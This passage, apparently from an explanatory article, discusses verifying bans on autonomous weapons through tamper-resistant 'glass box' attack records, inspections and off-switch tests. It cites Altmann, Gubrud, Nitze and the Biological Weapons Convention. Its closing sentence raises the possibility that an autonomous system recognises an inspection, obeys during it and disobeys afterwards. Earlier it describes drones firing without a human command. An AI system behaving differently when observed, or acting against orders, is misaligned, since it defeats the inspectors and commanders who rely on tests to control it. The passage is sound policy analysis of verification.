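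The scheme could help an army detect weapons that act against its orders. If one of the 200 drones fired without a human command, its glass box would record a shot with no matching hash from a console, but the army would have this evidence only after the shot. A designer could connect the glass box to the firing circuit so that the weapon could not fire until it received a valid code. This lock would have to resist tampering by both the enemy and the drone's own software.

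Small attack drones usually destroy themselves, and any glass box on board, when they hit the target. The console's record would survive, but inspectors could compare it with the drone's own record only if the drone had transmitted its data before impact, which jamming often prevents.

#### Records, inspections and warning time

When Altmann published *Verification Is Possible* in 2024, around 40 countries possessed armed uncrewed aircraft and around 30 produced them, so a complete ban on these aircraft would have been much harder to obtain than in 2013. Altmann still argued that secure records could help prove that people had controlled an attack. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann proposed combining the records with routine inspections of factories, test sites and bases. They expected national intelligence agencies to detect any prohibited programme large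 enough to be a serious strategic threat.

One argument made in 2013 was that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be difficult to hide. The war in Ukraine has weakened this argument. An army that flies thousands of drones in combat can test new targeting software on some of them without an observer seeing anything unusual.

Whether such a system would be good enough depends on what states want from it. *AI Verification* (2021) quotes a test from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, under which verification is effective if it detects any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Glass boxes would fail this test against a surprise attack, because an army could change the software on thousands of drones overnight and use them before an inspector returned. They might still deter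 a government that expected to have to explain each suspicious strike afterwards.

Nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University. Some rules hold without it, and Gubrud and Altmann cite the ban on blinding lasers as an example. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections either, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recounts. Autonomy is closer to the biological case, because it is useful in battle and easy to conceal.

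Another study in AMC Insights finds that verification works best when an agreement gives inspectors deep access and clear triggers for using it. The glass-box scheme has a clear trigger, a suspicious attack, but deliberately gives inspectors very little access until one occurs.

A working off switch would be easier to demonstrate than the absence of an autonomous mode. Inspectors could pick 20 drones at random, watch a crew launch them, and decide when to order a stop. If each drone had an independent 1 per cent chance of disobeying, the inspectors would have an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the drones could only all fail together, that chance would be 1 per cent, because launching 20 identical drones under identical conditions would be a single test. A system that could recognise an inspection might obey during it and disobey later.
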